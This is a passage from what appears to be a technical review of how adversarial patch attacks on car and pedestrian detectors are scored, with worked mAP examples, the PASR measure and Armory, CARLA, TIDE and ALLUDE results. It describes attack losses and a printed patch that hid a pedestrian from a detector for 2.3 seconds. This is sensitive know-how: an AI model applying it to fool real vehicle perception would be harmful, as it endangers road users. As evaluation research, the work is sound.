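Because step 1 puts the boxes from all the images in one list, a high-confidence false box in one image can lower the score for cars the detector found correctly in other images. A patch that fills a single scene with such boxes can therefore lower the result for the whole test set.

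The smoothing in step 5 is necessary because precision falls with every false box and rises again with every correct one, so the raw curve zigzags. The standard rule comes from PASCAL VOC, a series of detection contests that ended in 2012. As Everingham and Winn (2012) explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, the software replaces the precision at each recall r with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one:

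P_smooth(r) = max over r′ ≥ r of P(r′)

The smoothed curve consists of flat steps, so the area under it is a sum of rectangles:

AP = Σ (r_n − r_(n−1)) × P_smooth(r_n)

Here r_1, r_2 and so on are the recall values that the detector reaches, and r_0 is zero. A detector that finds every object before reporting any false detections has an AP of 1, or 100%. Recall levels that a detector never reaches add nothing to its AP.

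### Four cars and two attacks

Suppose the test images contain four cars and "car" is the only class. Without a patch, the detector reports three boxes, all correct, and misses the fourth car.

| Box | Confidence | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Correct | 0.90 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 3/3 | 3/4 |

Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.75, where the curve ends, so the AP is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Whenever a detector reports no false boxes, its AP equals its recall.

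Attack A hides two of the three cars the detector had found. One correct box remains, with a precision of 1 and recall of 0.25, so the AP is 0.25.

Under attack B, the detector still outputs the same three correct boxes, plus six false ones with confidence scores above 0.95.

| Box | Precision so far | Recall so far | Smoothed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six false boxes | 0/6 | 0 | 3/9 |
| Correct | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/9 |
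| Correct | 2/8 | 2/4 | 3/9 |
| Correct | 3/9 | 3/4 | 3/9 |

Precision peaks at 3/9 on the last box, and the smoothing rule extends that value back to the start of the curve. The AP is 0.75 × 3/9 = 0.25, the same as under attack A. (Without smoothing it would be about 0.18.)

Both attacks lower AP by 50 percentage points, or 67% of its original value, but they would give a car's software very different information. Under attack A, the software receives no detection of three of the four cars, so the car it controls could hit one. Under attack B, the software receives the same three detections as before, plus six detections of cars that don't exist, so the car might brake unnecessarily.

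The effect of the six false boxes also depends on how they rank by confidence. If they all scored below 0.80, they would rank after the last correct box. Precision would still be 1 at every recall the detector reaches, and AP would stay at 0.75. If they ranked between the first and second correct boxes, AP would be about 0.42. An attack can therefore produce hundreds of low-confidence false boxes without changing AP.

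### Small differences between scoring rules

Software packages measure the area in different ways. According to Everingham and Winn, PASCAL VOC originally averaged the smoothed precision at 11 recall values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), and switched to the exact area in 2010. COCO, a larger photograph collection with its own contest, uses 101 recall values. In the four-car example, the three rules give slightly different results:

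| Scene | Exact area | 11 values | 101 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| Attack A | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.257 |
| Attack B | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.251 |

Padilla and colleagues work through a larger example with 24 boxes and 15 real objects. The 11-value rule gives an AP of 26.84% and the exact area gives 24.56%. Two boxes, one correct and one false, have the same confidence of 95%, and the correct one is listed first. If the false one came first, the exact area would be about 22.3%. COCO breaks such ties by keeping the order in which the detector submitted the boxes, according to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018).

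The rules also differ when several boxes cover the same object. Some software counts the box with the highest confidence as correct, while other software counts the one with the greatest overlap. Padilla and colleagues use overlap, so in one of their images a box with 54% confidence counts as correct and another with 71% counts as false.

A difference of two or three points in mAP between attacks in different papers could come from the scoring software alone, though the software matters little when a patch cuts mAP from 75% to 25%. Within one study, researchers need to score the clean and attacked images with the same software and settings.

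### What a wrong label costs

Mean average precision is the average of the AP values for all N classes:

mAP = (AP_1 + AP_2 + … + AP_N) / N

Every class has equal weight in mean average precision, however many objects it contains. If a test set has 500 cars and five bicycles, and the detector produces no false boxes, missing one bicycle lowers the score as much as missing 100 cars.

A patch that changes a car's label to "truck" can lower the AP of both classes. Suppose the images also contain two trucks, and the detector finds both. Without a patch, AP is 0.75 for cars and 1 for trucks, so mAP is 0.875. The patch then changes the label of one of the three cars that the detector had found.

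| What happens to the car | AP, cars | AP, trucks | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found as before | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Disappears | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 |
| Labelled "truck", ranked below the real trucks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 |
| Labelled "truck", ranked above the real trucks | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.583 |

The last row has the lowest mAP, although missing the car altogether would probably be more dangerous. If the images contained no real trucks, recall for trucks could not be calculated, and evaluation software would normally leave trucks out of the average. The wrong label would then lower only the score for cars. How much a mislabelled car lowers mAP therefore depends partly on what else is in the test images.

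One way to separate the two kinds of error is to recalculate AP with all classes merged into one, so that a correctly placed box counts whatever its label. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They also measure the share of real objects for which the highest-confidence box with enough overlap has the right label. The table gives their results for YOLOv3, with each drop shown as a percentage of the clean score.

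| Attack | Aim | Fall in mAP | Fall in merged-class AP | Fall in correctly labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Wrong labels | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| OSFD | Any errors | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| PhantomSponges | False boxes, with the real ones kept | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

EBAD lowers mAP almost as much as OSFD, but the two attacks cause different errors. Under EBAD, the merged-class score, which ignores labels, falls by less than a fifth, so YOLOv3 still locates most of the objects but mislabels many of them. Under OSFD, it largely fails to pick out the objects among its other detections.

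PhantomSponges shows the opposite problem. It is designed to fill the output with false boxes, but it lowers mAP by only 16%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attack using one fixed pattern for every image. Low confidence scores may also contribute, since false boxes ranked below all the correct ones don't affect AP. All three attacks alter the whole image, so these figures illustrate how the measures behave but don't measure how strong a patch would be.

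### One overlap threshold or ten

An AP value also depends on how much a predicted box must overlap a real object to count as correct. PASCAL VOC requires an IoU above 0.5, and the result is often called AP50 or mAP50. COCO's evaluation code repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and COCO's main score is the average over all thresholds and classes.

Suppose that the three correct boxes in the clean four-car example have IoUs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.62, in order of confidence.

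| IoU thresholds | Boxes that pass | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

AP50 is 0.75, while the COCO average is (3 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.25 + 0) / 10 = 0.45. If a patch makes all three boxes looser, with an IoU of 0.57 each, AP50 stays at 0.75, but the COCO average falls to 0.15 because the boxes pass only two of the ten thresholds. A study could therefore report that this patch had no effect if it used AP50, or that it cut mAP by two-thirds if it used the COCO average.

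The choice of overlap threshold can change which detector scores higher. In results that Padilla and colleagues collected, YOLOv3 has an AP50 of 57.9% on COCO and one version of Faster R-CNN has 55.7%. On the average over ten thresholds, Faster R-CNN leads by 34.9% to 33.0% because its boxes fit the objects more tightly.

*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), which proposes a rival measure, points out that "mAP" can mean either the score at the 0.5 threshold or the average over ten thresholds. Winter and colleagues found that attack studies generally use the 0.5 threshold. That score suits checking whether the car detects an obstacle at all, while the ten-threshold average better shows whether a patch shifts or shrinks the boxes.

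### Why attack studies use mAP

Any measure with a fixed confidence threshold favours some attacks over others. Detectors have different default thresholds, so a patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.7 may hide the object from one detector but not another. AP uses the whole ranked list of detections instead of a single threshold, which makes it easier to compare detectors whose confidence scores have different scales.

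But a car's software has to choose a threshold, and AP doesn't show which one to use. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* criticises AP for this and gives the example of a detection system that discards every box scoring below 0.8. Suppose a patch lowers the scores of the three correct boxes in the four-car example from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and adds no false boxes. The boxes stay in the same order, so AP is still 0.75, but software with a threshold of 0.5 would now report no cars.

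In practice, AP often still depends on a confidence cut-off, because many detectors discard low-confidence boxes before AP is calculated. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detector would discard the third box in this example, and AP would be 0.50. A study that reports mAP should therefore state its cut-off.

The second advantage is that mAP counts both misses and false alarms. An attacker might succeed by causing either, and a success rate that counts only hidden objects would give attack B a score of zero. A defence could also improve its success rate by reporting boxes everywhere, but mAP would penalise the extra boxes if they ranked high.

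A third advantage is that detectors already have published mAP scores on standard photograph collections, which a tester can use to check that a detector works normally before the attack. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends measuring mAP before and after an attack, and supplementing it with separate measures for disappearances, wrong labels and hallucinations. Its terms differ from those in most attack papers. It calls the score on all the attacked images "robust" performance, and uses "adversarial" performance only for samples that the model got right before the attack.

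Phute and colleagues also argue in *ALLUDE* that mAP50 remains meaningful when the detector often misses the target without an attack. They object that the usual frame-based success rate assumes the detector would otherwise have found the target in every frame. In their CARLA scenes it often did not. Without an attack, mAP50 was 0.89 when the camera flew over a car, and in 14 of the 100 test configurations the detector never found the object.

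This is a stronger argument for reporting the clean result than for using mAP. In those 14 configurations, an adversarial mAP of zero would look like a perfect attack, so Phute and colleagues had to exclude them. They counted an attack as successful if mAP50 fell below 0.5, which happened in 40 of the remaining 86 configurations, or 47%. Counting the other 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%. Some of the success rates in the previous section avoid the same problem by leaving out such frames.

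### Pedestrians in pieces

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) argues that mAP exaggerates the danger of many patches. It describes two situations in which mAP falls even though the detector still reports an object where the pedestrian is standing.

A patch can split a single box into several fragments. Suppose a pedestrian fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. With the patch, the detector reports one box of 40 by 45 pixels around the head and chest, and another of 40 by 40 around the legs. Their IoUs with the full rectangle are 0.45 and 0.40, both below the 0.5 threshold. The evaluation software therefore records two false detections and a missed pedestrian, although the two boxes together cover 85% of the rectangle.

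In the other, the detector reports a single box that is too small, for example around only the upper body. This also counts as one false box and one miss.

Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still slow down or stop in both situations, so the attack has not created a real danger. They make the same objection to ordinary success rates, which usually use the same IoU threshold. However, they did not test the car's response with driving software, and it may not always slow down or stop. For example, software that estimates distance from the bottom edge of a box could place a pedestrian too far away if the box ended at the waist.

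mAP can understate the danger. If a detector finds 99 of 100 pedestrians and makes no false detections, its AP is 0.99, even if the pedestrian it misses is directly in front of the car.

### The practical attack success rate

Cao and colleagues propose a replacement, the practical attack success rate (PASR). A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no reported box overlaps them at all:

hidden = 1 if the IoU with every reported box is 0, and otherwise 0

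An image counts as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden. The calculation excludes images in which the detector found nobody before the attack:

PASR = images with at least one hidden pedestrian / images in which the detector found a person before the attack

Cao and colleagues optimised most of their patches on YOLO v2, pasted them onto every person in eight collections of photographs, and tested several detectors. The table shows average results for Faster R-CNN. The ground truth is the detector's own output on the clean images, so mAP without a patch would be 100%. T-SEA is an attack from 2023, the T-shirt pattern dates from 2020, and P³A is their own attack.

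| Patch | mAP | Ordinary success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| T-shirt pattern | 62.9% | 36.5% | 44.9% |
| P³A | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA lowers mAP by 29 points more than random noise does, but its PASR is only three points higher. The T-shirt pattern lowers mAP less than T-SEA does but has a much higher PASR. P³A has by far the lowest mAP, yet its PASR on this detector is less than three points above the T-shirt pattern's.

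The ordinary success rate helps explain the difference. It is the share of people without a valid box, so subtracting it from 100% gives the detector's recall. With the T-shirt pattern, recall is 63.5% and mAP is 62.9%, so false boxes did very little to lower the score. With T-SEA, recall is 67.6% but mAP is only 53.4%. The 14-point gap must come mainly from false boxes that rank above correct ones. This fits Cao and colleagues' account of fragmented boxes, although the averages can't show whether the false boxes were on parts of people or elsewhere in the image.

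### Stricter for each person, looser for each image

PASR's test for each pedestrian is stricter on the attack than the usual one, because the attack fails if a box overlaps the person by even one pixel, and in a crowd that box could belong to somebody else. The formula doesn't mention labels, so taken literally, a box labelled "bench" would also count as detecting the pedestrian.

PASR's test for each image is looser, because hiding one person is enough to count as a success. If a patch had a 10% chance of completely hiding each pedestrian, independently of the others, PASR would be 10% for images with one pedestrian, 41% for images with five and 65% for images with ten, even though the patch would be equally strong in all three cases.

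The results for random noise show this effect. If no box touches a person, that person also has no valid box, so the share of completely hidden people cannot exceed the ordinary success rate of 17.0%. The PASR is 23.1%, and the excess must come from counting images instead of people.

The measures can diverge widely on a single image. Suppose it contains five pedestrians, and the detector finds two correctly, splits two others into two fragments each, and misses the fifth.

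| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary success rate | 3/5 = 60% |
| Share of people completely hidden | 1/5 = 20% |
| PASR | 1/1 = 100% |
| AP, fragments ranked below the correct boxes | 0.40 |
| AP, fragments ranked above the correct boxes | 0.13 |

Cao and colleagues defend the looser rule by arguing that missing a single critical pedestrian, such as someone in the car's path, could cause a collision. They also cite a US regulation on automatic emergency braking that requires a 100% pass rate in its tests. But their formula gives a hidden person on the far pavement the same weight as one in front of the car. Also reporting the share of completely hidden people would be more informative, preferably with separate figures for those near the car or in its path.

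### An attack designed for the new measure

Most attacks on person detectors optimise the patch to lower confidence scores alone. Cao and colleagues argue that this leaves room for fragments, because a poorly placed box with moderate confidence can survive after the original box has gone. Their loss therefore includes the overlap:

L = average over images of max over boxes of ( objectness × P(person) × IoU with the largest person )

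The maximum covers the ten highest-confidence boxes in each image. The largest person was chosen because that person is usually closest to the car and because hiding one person is enough for PASR.

Suppose one box covers nearly the whole pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.9, while another covers only a fragment, with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.3. With a loss based on confidence alone, the optimiser would work on the fragment box first. This loss multiplies confidence by IoU, which gives 0.45 for the whole-person box and 0.24 for the fragment box, so the optimiser works on the whole-person box until its product drops below the fragment box's.

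The loss only partly matches PASR. A fragment with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.1 has a product of 0.08, so removing it barely lowers the loss, but it still counts as a detection under PASR. Cao and colleagues report such failures, in which the detector put one box on the head and another on the patch and lower body. Using IoU alone as the loss also failed. It reduced the overlap to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to report the person.

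P³A also differs from T-SEA by adding a wide border to the training photograph in half of the optimisation steps, on average. The border makes the people smaller relative to the image, as they are in pictures from a car's camera. On high-resolution driving photographs, P³A had a higher average PASR than T-SEA for each of the eight detectors used to optimise the patches. The improvement ranged from about 5 to 13 points, but it reflects the combined effect of the border and the new loss.

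On one collection of ordinary low-resolution photographs, P³A was clearly a stronger attack than T-SEA by mAP, but weaker by PASR, the measure it was designed for. With patches optimised on YOLOv5 and tested on other detectors, P³A lowered mAP to 34.2%, compared with 55.7% for T-SEA, but its PASR was 21.7%, compared with 28.4%.

Cao and colleagues also tested a printed patch. A pedestrian stood still with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest while a car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h, and a phone inside the car filmed them. With blank paper, the detector YOLOv4-tiny found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With P³A, it missed them for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 9 frames for T-SEA and 12 for the best of the other patches tested. The car covered about 4.5 metres in that time, and the detector was still missing the pedestrian when the car reached them.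 The test used a small, fast detector and no braking software, so it doesn't show whether a self-driving car would have stopped.

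## When mAP falls in CARLA tests, have the objects disappeared?

When mAP falls, objects have sometimes disappeared, but not always. In Armory's tests on CARLA images, one attack hid most of the objects that the detector had found, while another cut mAP in half and hid almost nothing. We can tell these cases apart because Armory publishes the rates of true positives, misclassifications, disappearances and hallucinations alongside mAP.

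### The images and the detectors

The street-level test set that Armory describes has 30 images, ten each with a small, medium or large green panel for the patch. Even the large panels cover no more than 1% of the image. In an 800 by 600 pixel image, that is 4,800 pixels, or a square about 69 pixels wide. The January 2022 baseline has separate scores for each group of ten images. Later baselines use 15 to 31 images, some of which show the scene from overhead.

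The detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN. One takes only colour images, and another also takes a depth image, which records the distance to each point.

The images without an attack still show the bare green panel, which serves as a control, so the falls in the table come from the pattern and not from the panel blocking the view. All the results are for colour images and undefended detectors. Each cell gives the figure without an attack first.

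| Test | Attack | mAP | True positive rate | Disappearance rate | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, small patches (10 images) | Robust DPatch | 43% to 19% | 57% to 54% | 37% to 40% | 0.8 to 7.6 |
| January 2022, medium patches (10 images) | Robust DPatch | 48% to 24% | 60% to 61% | 39% to 39% | 1.2 to 12.4 |
| January 2022, large patches (10 images) | Robust DPatch | 38% to 17% | 59% to 57% | 36% to 37% | 1.0 to 10.3 |
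| Later street-level test set (20 images) | Robust DPatch | 79% to 72% | 82% to 65% | 16% to 32% | 4.1 to 4.8 |
| Later street-level test set (20 images) | Adversarial Patch | 79% to 38% | 82% to 57% | 16% to 40% | 4.1 to 42.6 |
| Overhead development set (20 images) | Robust DPatch | 65% to 43% | 68% to 57% | 29% to 40% | 3.1 to 16.9 |
| Overhead development set (20 images) | Adversarial Patch | 65% to 5% | 68% to 19% | 29% to 80% | 3.1 to 56.1 |

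"Adversarial Patch" is Armory's name for the stronger of its two baseline attacks, the one with a differentiable pasting step.

### Half the mAP gone, and the objects still there

With medium patches in January 2022, mAP halved, even though the detector found slightly more objects than before. The number of false boxes in the ten images rose from 12 to 124. All of them had a confidence above 0.5, so many probably ranked above correct boxes, which lowers AP.

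The small and large patches gave similar results. In averages calculated from Armory's figures for all 30 images, the true positive rate fell from about 59% to 57%, while hallucinations rose from 1 per image to about 10.

Ten images per group is very few, but a larger test showed the same pattern. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, ran a version of Robust DPatch on 165 of Armory's CARLA images, using Armory's own detector. Without their defence, mAP fell from 44.7% to 19.3%. The disappearance rate rose only from 43.7% to 44.9%, while hallucinations rose from 0.8 to 7.2 per image. The January result therefore did not depend on the particular images Armory chose, although it could still be specific to this detector and this type of attack.

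The detector was already poor in these results, missing more than a third of the objects in Armory's test images before any attack.

### The later street-level tests

On the 20 later street-level images, the Adversarial Patch attack raised the disappearance rate from 16% to 40% and the total number of false boxes from 82 to 851.

We can get a rough idea of how much each failure contributed. With a true positive rate of 57% and no false boxes, mAP would have been about 57% or higher, because AP then equals recall. It was 38%. The false boxes therefore cost about 19 points or more, nearly half of the 41-point fall. (This is only approximate, because Armory averages the true positive rate over images and mAP over classes.)

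On the same images, Robust DPatch cut the true positive rate by 17 points, to 65%, but cut mAP by only seven points, to 72%. An mAP above the true positive rate looks impossible, since AP can't normally exceed the detector's recall.

The two measures probably count different boxes, though this is an inference that Armory does not state. Armory Library's rates ignore boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or less, while mAP can also use lower-confidence boxes. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, which documents a different test with YOLOv3, gives a default confidence cut-off of 0.05 and notes that lowering it to zero may raise mAP.

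Suppose a detector finds eight of ten cars, all with confidence above 0.5, and reports no false boxes. Its true positive rate is 80% and its AP is 0.80. A patch then lowers the confidence of two correct boxes to 0.4, and the detector reports one false box at 0.45. The true positive rate drops to 60%, and Armory records two more disappearances. But the two boxes are still in the ranked list, with only one false box above them, so AP only falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 8/9, or about 0.78.

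Averaging may also explain part of the gap. Armory calculates the rates image by image but mAP over the whole test set, so a lost car lowers the true positive rate more if it was the only object in its image.

If the low-confidence explanation is right, many of the objects that "disappeared" under Robust DPatch still had boxes around them, but software with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would ignore those boxes. The small fall in mAP in this test understates the patch's effect, whereas the large fall in the January tests would have overstated how many objects the patch hid.

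Wrong labels contributed almost nothing to these results. In all five street-level rows of the table, the misclassification rate was the same with and without the attack, to the nearest percentage point. One reason may be that the January detector had only three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights), which don't look much alike. The attacker also wasn't aiming for a particular label. A detector with dozens of similar classes might well make more labelling errors.

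### Seen from overhead

The overhead images give the clearest case of objects disappearing. The Adversarial Patch attack cut the true positive rate from 68% to 19%, so the detector missed nearly three-quarters of the objects it had been finding. On a separate set of 15 overhead test images, the disappearance rate rose from 42% to 81%, and mAP fell from 60% to 4%.

False boxes also increased here, to more than 50 per image in both sets. They help explain why mAP fell as low as 5% on the development set even though the detector still found 19% of the objects.

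Robust DPatch had a more mixed effect. On the development set, it lowered the true positive rate by 11 points and mAP by 22, and it raised hallucinations from about three per image to 17. The misclassification rate stayed at 3% under Robust DPatch and fell to 1% under Adversarial Patch, presumably because the detector can't mislabel an object it no longer detects.

The overhead baselines differ from the street-level ones in their scenes and version of Armory as well as in viewpoint, so comparing them doesn't show that overhead cameras are easier to attack.

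### When the detector also receives depth

In January 2022, when the attacker could change only the colour image, medium patches barely lowered the mAP of the detector that also used depth, from 58% to 56%. Its true positive rate stayed at 66%, and hallucinations rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per image. Patches of the same size had halved the colour-only detector's mAP.

In later tests, the attacker could also alter the depth image, by up to 3 metres in most cases. The table shows the effect of the Adversarial Patch attack under those rules.

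| Images | mAP | True positive rate | Hallucinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level, development set (31) | 87% to 66% | 88% to 83% | 1.2 to 10.7 |
| Street-level, test set (20) | 90% to 50% | 94% to 75% | 1.0 to 22.6 |
| Overhead, development set (20) | 66% to 14% | 68% to 41% | 2.9 to 29.5 |

False boxes seem to explain most of the fall in mAP on the 31 street-level development images, where the detector still found 83% of the objects. On the overhead images, it also lost about two-fifths of the objects it had found before.

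In one overhead test, mAP fell from 58% to 19% and the disappearance rate rose from 39% to 72%, even though the settings limited the depth change to 3 centimetres, about the thickness of a board. This counts against reading the results above as evidence that depth protects a detector as long as the attacker can't change it.

### How TIDE separates the errors

Comparing mAP with the true positive rate gives only a rough split between missed objects and false boxes. For a better one, a tester needs every predicted box and a rule for assigning each error to a type. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, introduced a widely applicable tool for this, which sorts errors into six types:

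| Error type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | The box fits an object (IoU of at least 0.5) but has the wrong label |
| Localisation | The label is right, but the IoU is only 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Both | The label is wrong and the IoU is only 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Duplicate | The box would be correct, but a higher-scoring box has already matched the object |
| Background | The IoU with every object is 0.1 or less |
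| Missed | The detector did not find an object, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it |

Armory counts the badly placed pedestrian box, which has an IoU of 0.33, as both a disappearance and a hallucination, whereas TIDE counts it as a single localisation error.

TIDE then estimates how much each type of error lowers AP by correcting all the errors of that type and measuring how much AP rises. It corrects background errors by deleting the false boxes. A missed object has no box to correct, so TIDE removes the object from the count of real objects instead.

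In the four-car example, under attack A the detector missed three cars and produced no false boxes, while under attack B it missed one car and produced six high-ranking false boxes.

| Attack | AP | AP without the false boxes | AP without the missed cars in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Missed cars account for all of the drop in mAP under attack A. Under attack B, the false boxes lower mAP by 0.50 and the missed car lowers it by only 0.08.

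Correcting both errors under attack B raises AP by 0.75, but correcting each one separately gives increases that total only 0.58. Bolya and colleagues show that when an evaluator corrects errors one after another, the type corrected last tends to look more important than it is. For example, deleting the false boxes raises AP by 0.50 on its own, but by 0.67 if the missed car has already been removed from the count.

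The rough comparison for the overhead images has this problem. It amounts to deleting the false boxes first, which raises mAP from 5% to about 19%, and then restoring the lost objects, which raises it to 65%. Most of the drop is attributed to disappearance because the lost objects are restored last. Disappearance was clearly severe in that test, but these numbers don't give its exact share of the drop.

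### Error counts for patches drawn by CARLA

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment described earlier, in which CARLA itself drew the patch in 20 recreated scenes. The researchers attacked a Faster R-CNN from Armory that detects vehicles and pedestrians, and published TIDE error counts as well as AP50.

| Patch, as drawn by CARLA | Background errors | Localisation errors | Missed objects | AP50 |
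|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 303 | 44.81% |
| Plain green panel | 10 | 10 | 302 | 44.74% |
| Optimised without the engine | 16 | 19 | 314 | 38.73% |
| Optimised with the engine, barely visible | 110 | 19 | 436 | 4.22% |
| Optimised with the engine, no limit on colour changes | 157 | 30 | 476 | 0.00% |

The plain panel made almost no difference, which supports treating Armory's green panels as a fair control. With the strongest patch, the detector made 147 more background errors and missed 173 more objects than with no patch, while classification errors fell from one to zero. Background errors rose from about 0.5 to 8 per image, and missed objects rose from about 15 to 24 per image.

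Xu and colleagues attribute the AP50 of zero to very confident hallucinations that outrank the less confident detections of real objects, but the patch must also have removed real detections. Suppose the scenes contained 500 objects and the detector still found ten of them, all ranked below the 200 false boxes of various types that it reported. Precision would reach 10/210 at a recall of 10/500, which gives an AP of about 0.1%. Xu and colleagues report 0.00%, so almost no correct boxes can have survived anywhere in the list.

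We can't determine from the counts which type of failure lowered AP more, because a false box's effect on AP depends on its confidence rank. We would need to measure how much AP changes when each type is corrected.

TIDE also doesn't explain why the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly come from the part of the detector that assigns labels, not the part that positions the boxes. The rise from 13 to 30 localisation errors is therefore weak evidence that the patch pushed boxes out of place. Even so, counts like these are more informative than the example images from the CARLA test by Zhu and colleagues.

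### What can 20 images support?

These image sets can support a claim about a very large effect, but not a precise estimate of its size. Armory ran the Adversarial Patch attack against the colour-only detector on two sets of street-level images, using the same attack settings but slightly different versions of Armory. On the 31 development images, mAP fell by 22 points and hallucinations rose to 22 per image. On the 20 test images, mAP fell by 41 points and hallucinations rose to 43 per image. The attack looks almost twice as strong on the test images, so its apparent strength depends on which set is quoted.

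Small differences in the true positive rate mean little when a test uses few images. If the rate varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, its average has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points over 20 images and ±18 points over ten. A tester can estimate the change caused by a patch more precisely, because the same images appear with and without it, but only by analysing the change in each image.

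The effect can also vary between images, which an average doesn't show. The 851 false boxes in the later street-level test might be spread evenly over the 20 images, or a few images might contain most of them. Armory can save the rates for every image, so testers could report the spread with little extra work.

The one-point rise in the true positive rate with medium patches is therefore not evidence that the patch helped the detector. It's also unclear from the January scores whether large patches are weaker than small ones, because each size appeared in a different set of ten images. Robust DPatch increased the disappearance rate by 16 points on the later street-level test set but by only 8 on the development set, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

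The larger contrasts are more reliable. False boxes caused most of the fall in mAP in January 2022, and the test on 165 images supports this. Under the Adversarial Patch attack, disappearance was severe in both sets of overhead images, while false boxes and disappearances were both substantial in the later street-level images. All of these results come from versions of Faster R-CNN, though, and adding more images of the same kind wouldn't show whether a YOLO detector fails in the same way.

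## Under which conditions does a patch stop working, in simulation and before real cameras?

The Armory tests score patches on a few dozen fixed images, so they don't show what happens in fog, when the camera moves to the side, or when the target is a bus instead of a pedestrian. Researchers have studied such changes in two ways. Some optimise a new patch for each condition and count how often they succeed, which shows whether an attacker who knew the conditions in advance could find a patch that works. Others keep one patch and change the conditions, which shows how well it would keep working after the attacker has put it up. The two methods can give opposite results for the same factor.

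### One hundred attacks in CARLA's towns

Phute and colleagues took the first approach in July 2026 with ALLUDE, a test system built on CARLA's scenery. Its attacks change the texture of a whole object, which is closer to repainting the object than to putting a poster on it. The exceptions are the pedestrian, where the attacker can repaint only the clothes, and the stop sign, where the attacker can repaint only the face. Each colour value can change by up to half of its range.

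The researchers used Latin hypercube sampling to choose 100 of the 5,400 possible configurations. Each option appears about equally often, with ten configurations for each object and 20 for each camera path, so buses, for example, can be compared fairly with benches, averaged over everything else. But the sample covers under 2% of the combinations, which is too few to show whether fog matters only for distant objects.

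Under attack, mAP50 was below 0.5 in 40 of the 86 configurations in which the detector could find the object at all. These all count as successes regardless of the score without the attack, so a configuration that already scored 0.45 would count even if the texture did nothing. The second column of results below uses a different test, a fall in mAP50 of at least 0.1.

| Object | mAP50 below 0.5 | mAP50 down by at least 0.1 |
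|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Even with so few trials, the difference between the two extremes, the traffic light and the pedestrian, is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 100% for the traffic light and about 0% to 45% for the pedestrian.

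Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and fire hydrants mainly by their outlines, which paint can't change, whereas a bus offers a large surface to repaint. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings, because each kind of object is a single 3D model in a single place. The pedestrian is always on the same suburban pavement and the stop sign at the same rural junction. The engine also applies textures differently to different models, so the same limit on colour changes can produce a stronger pattern on one object than on another.

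The camera path was the other factor with a significant effect.

| Camera path | Distance from the object | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raised | Not stated | 78% |
| Tight orbit | About 5–10 m | 65% |
| Wide orbit | About 20–30 m | 45% |
| Fixed, in front | Not stated | 41% |
| Flyover | About 6–30 m | 20% |

Phute and colleagues conclude that fixed cameras are the easiest to attack and that success falls as the path becomes more complex. Their figures only partly support this, because the fixed camera in front of the object gave a lower success rate than either orbit. Distance may matter as much as movement, because the tight and wide orbits both circle the object completely and differ mainly in the camera's distance from it.

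To compare the factors, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an attack succeeds, then removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The model's fit fell by 22% without the object as a factor and by 10% without the camera path. It fell by 4% without weather, 2% without the optimisation method and less than 1% without the detector, but none of these last three effects was statistically significant.

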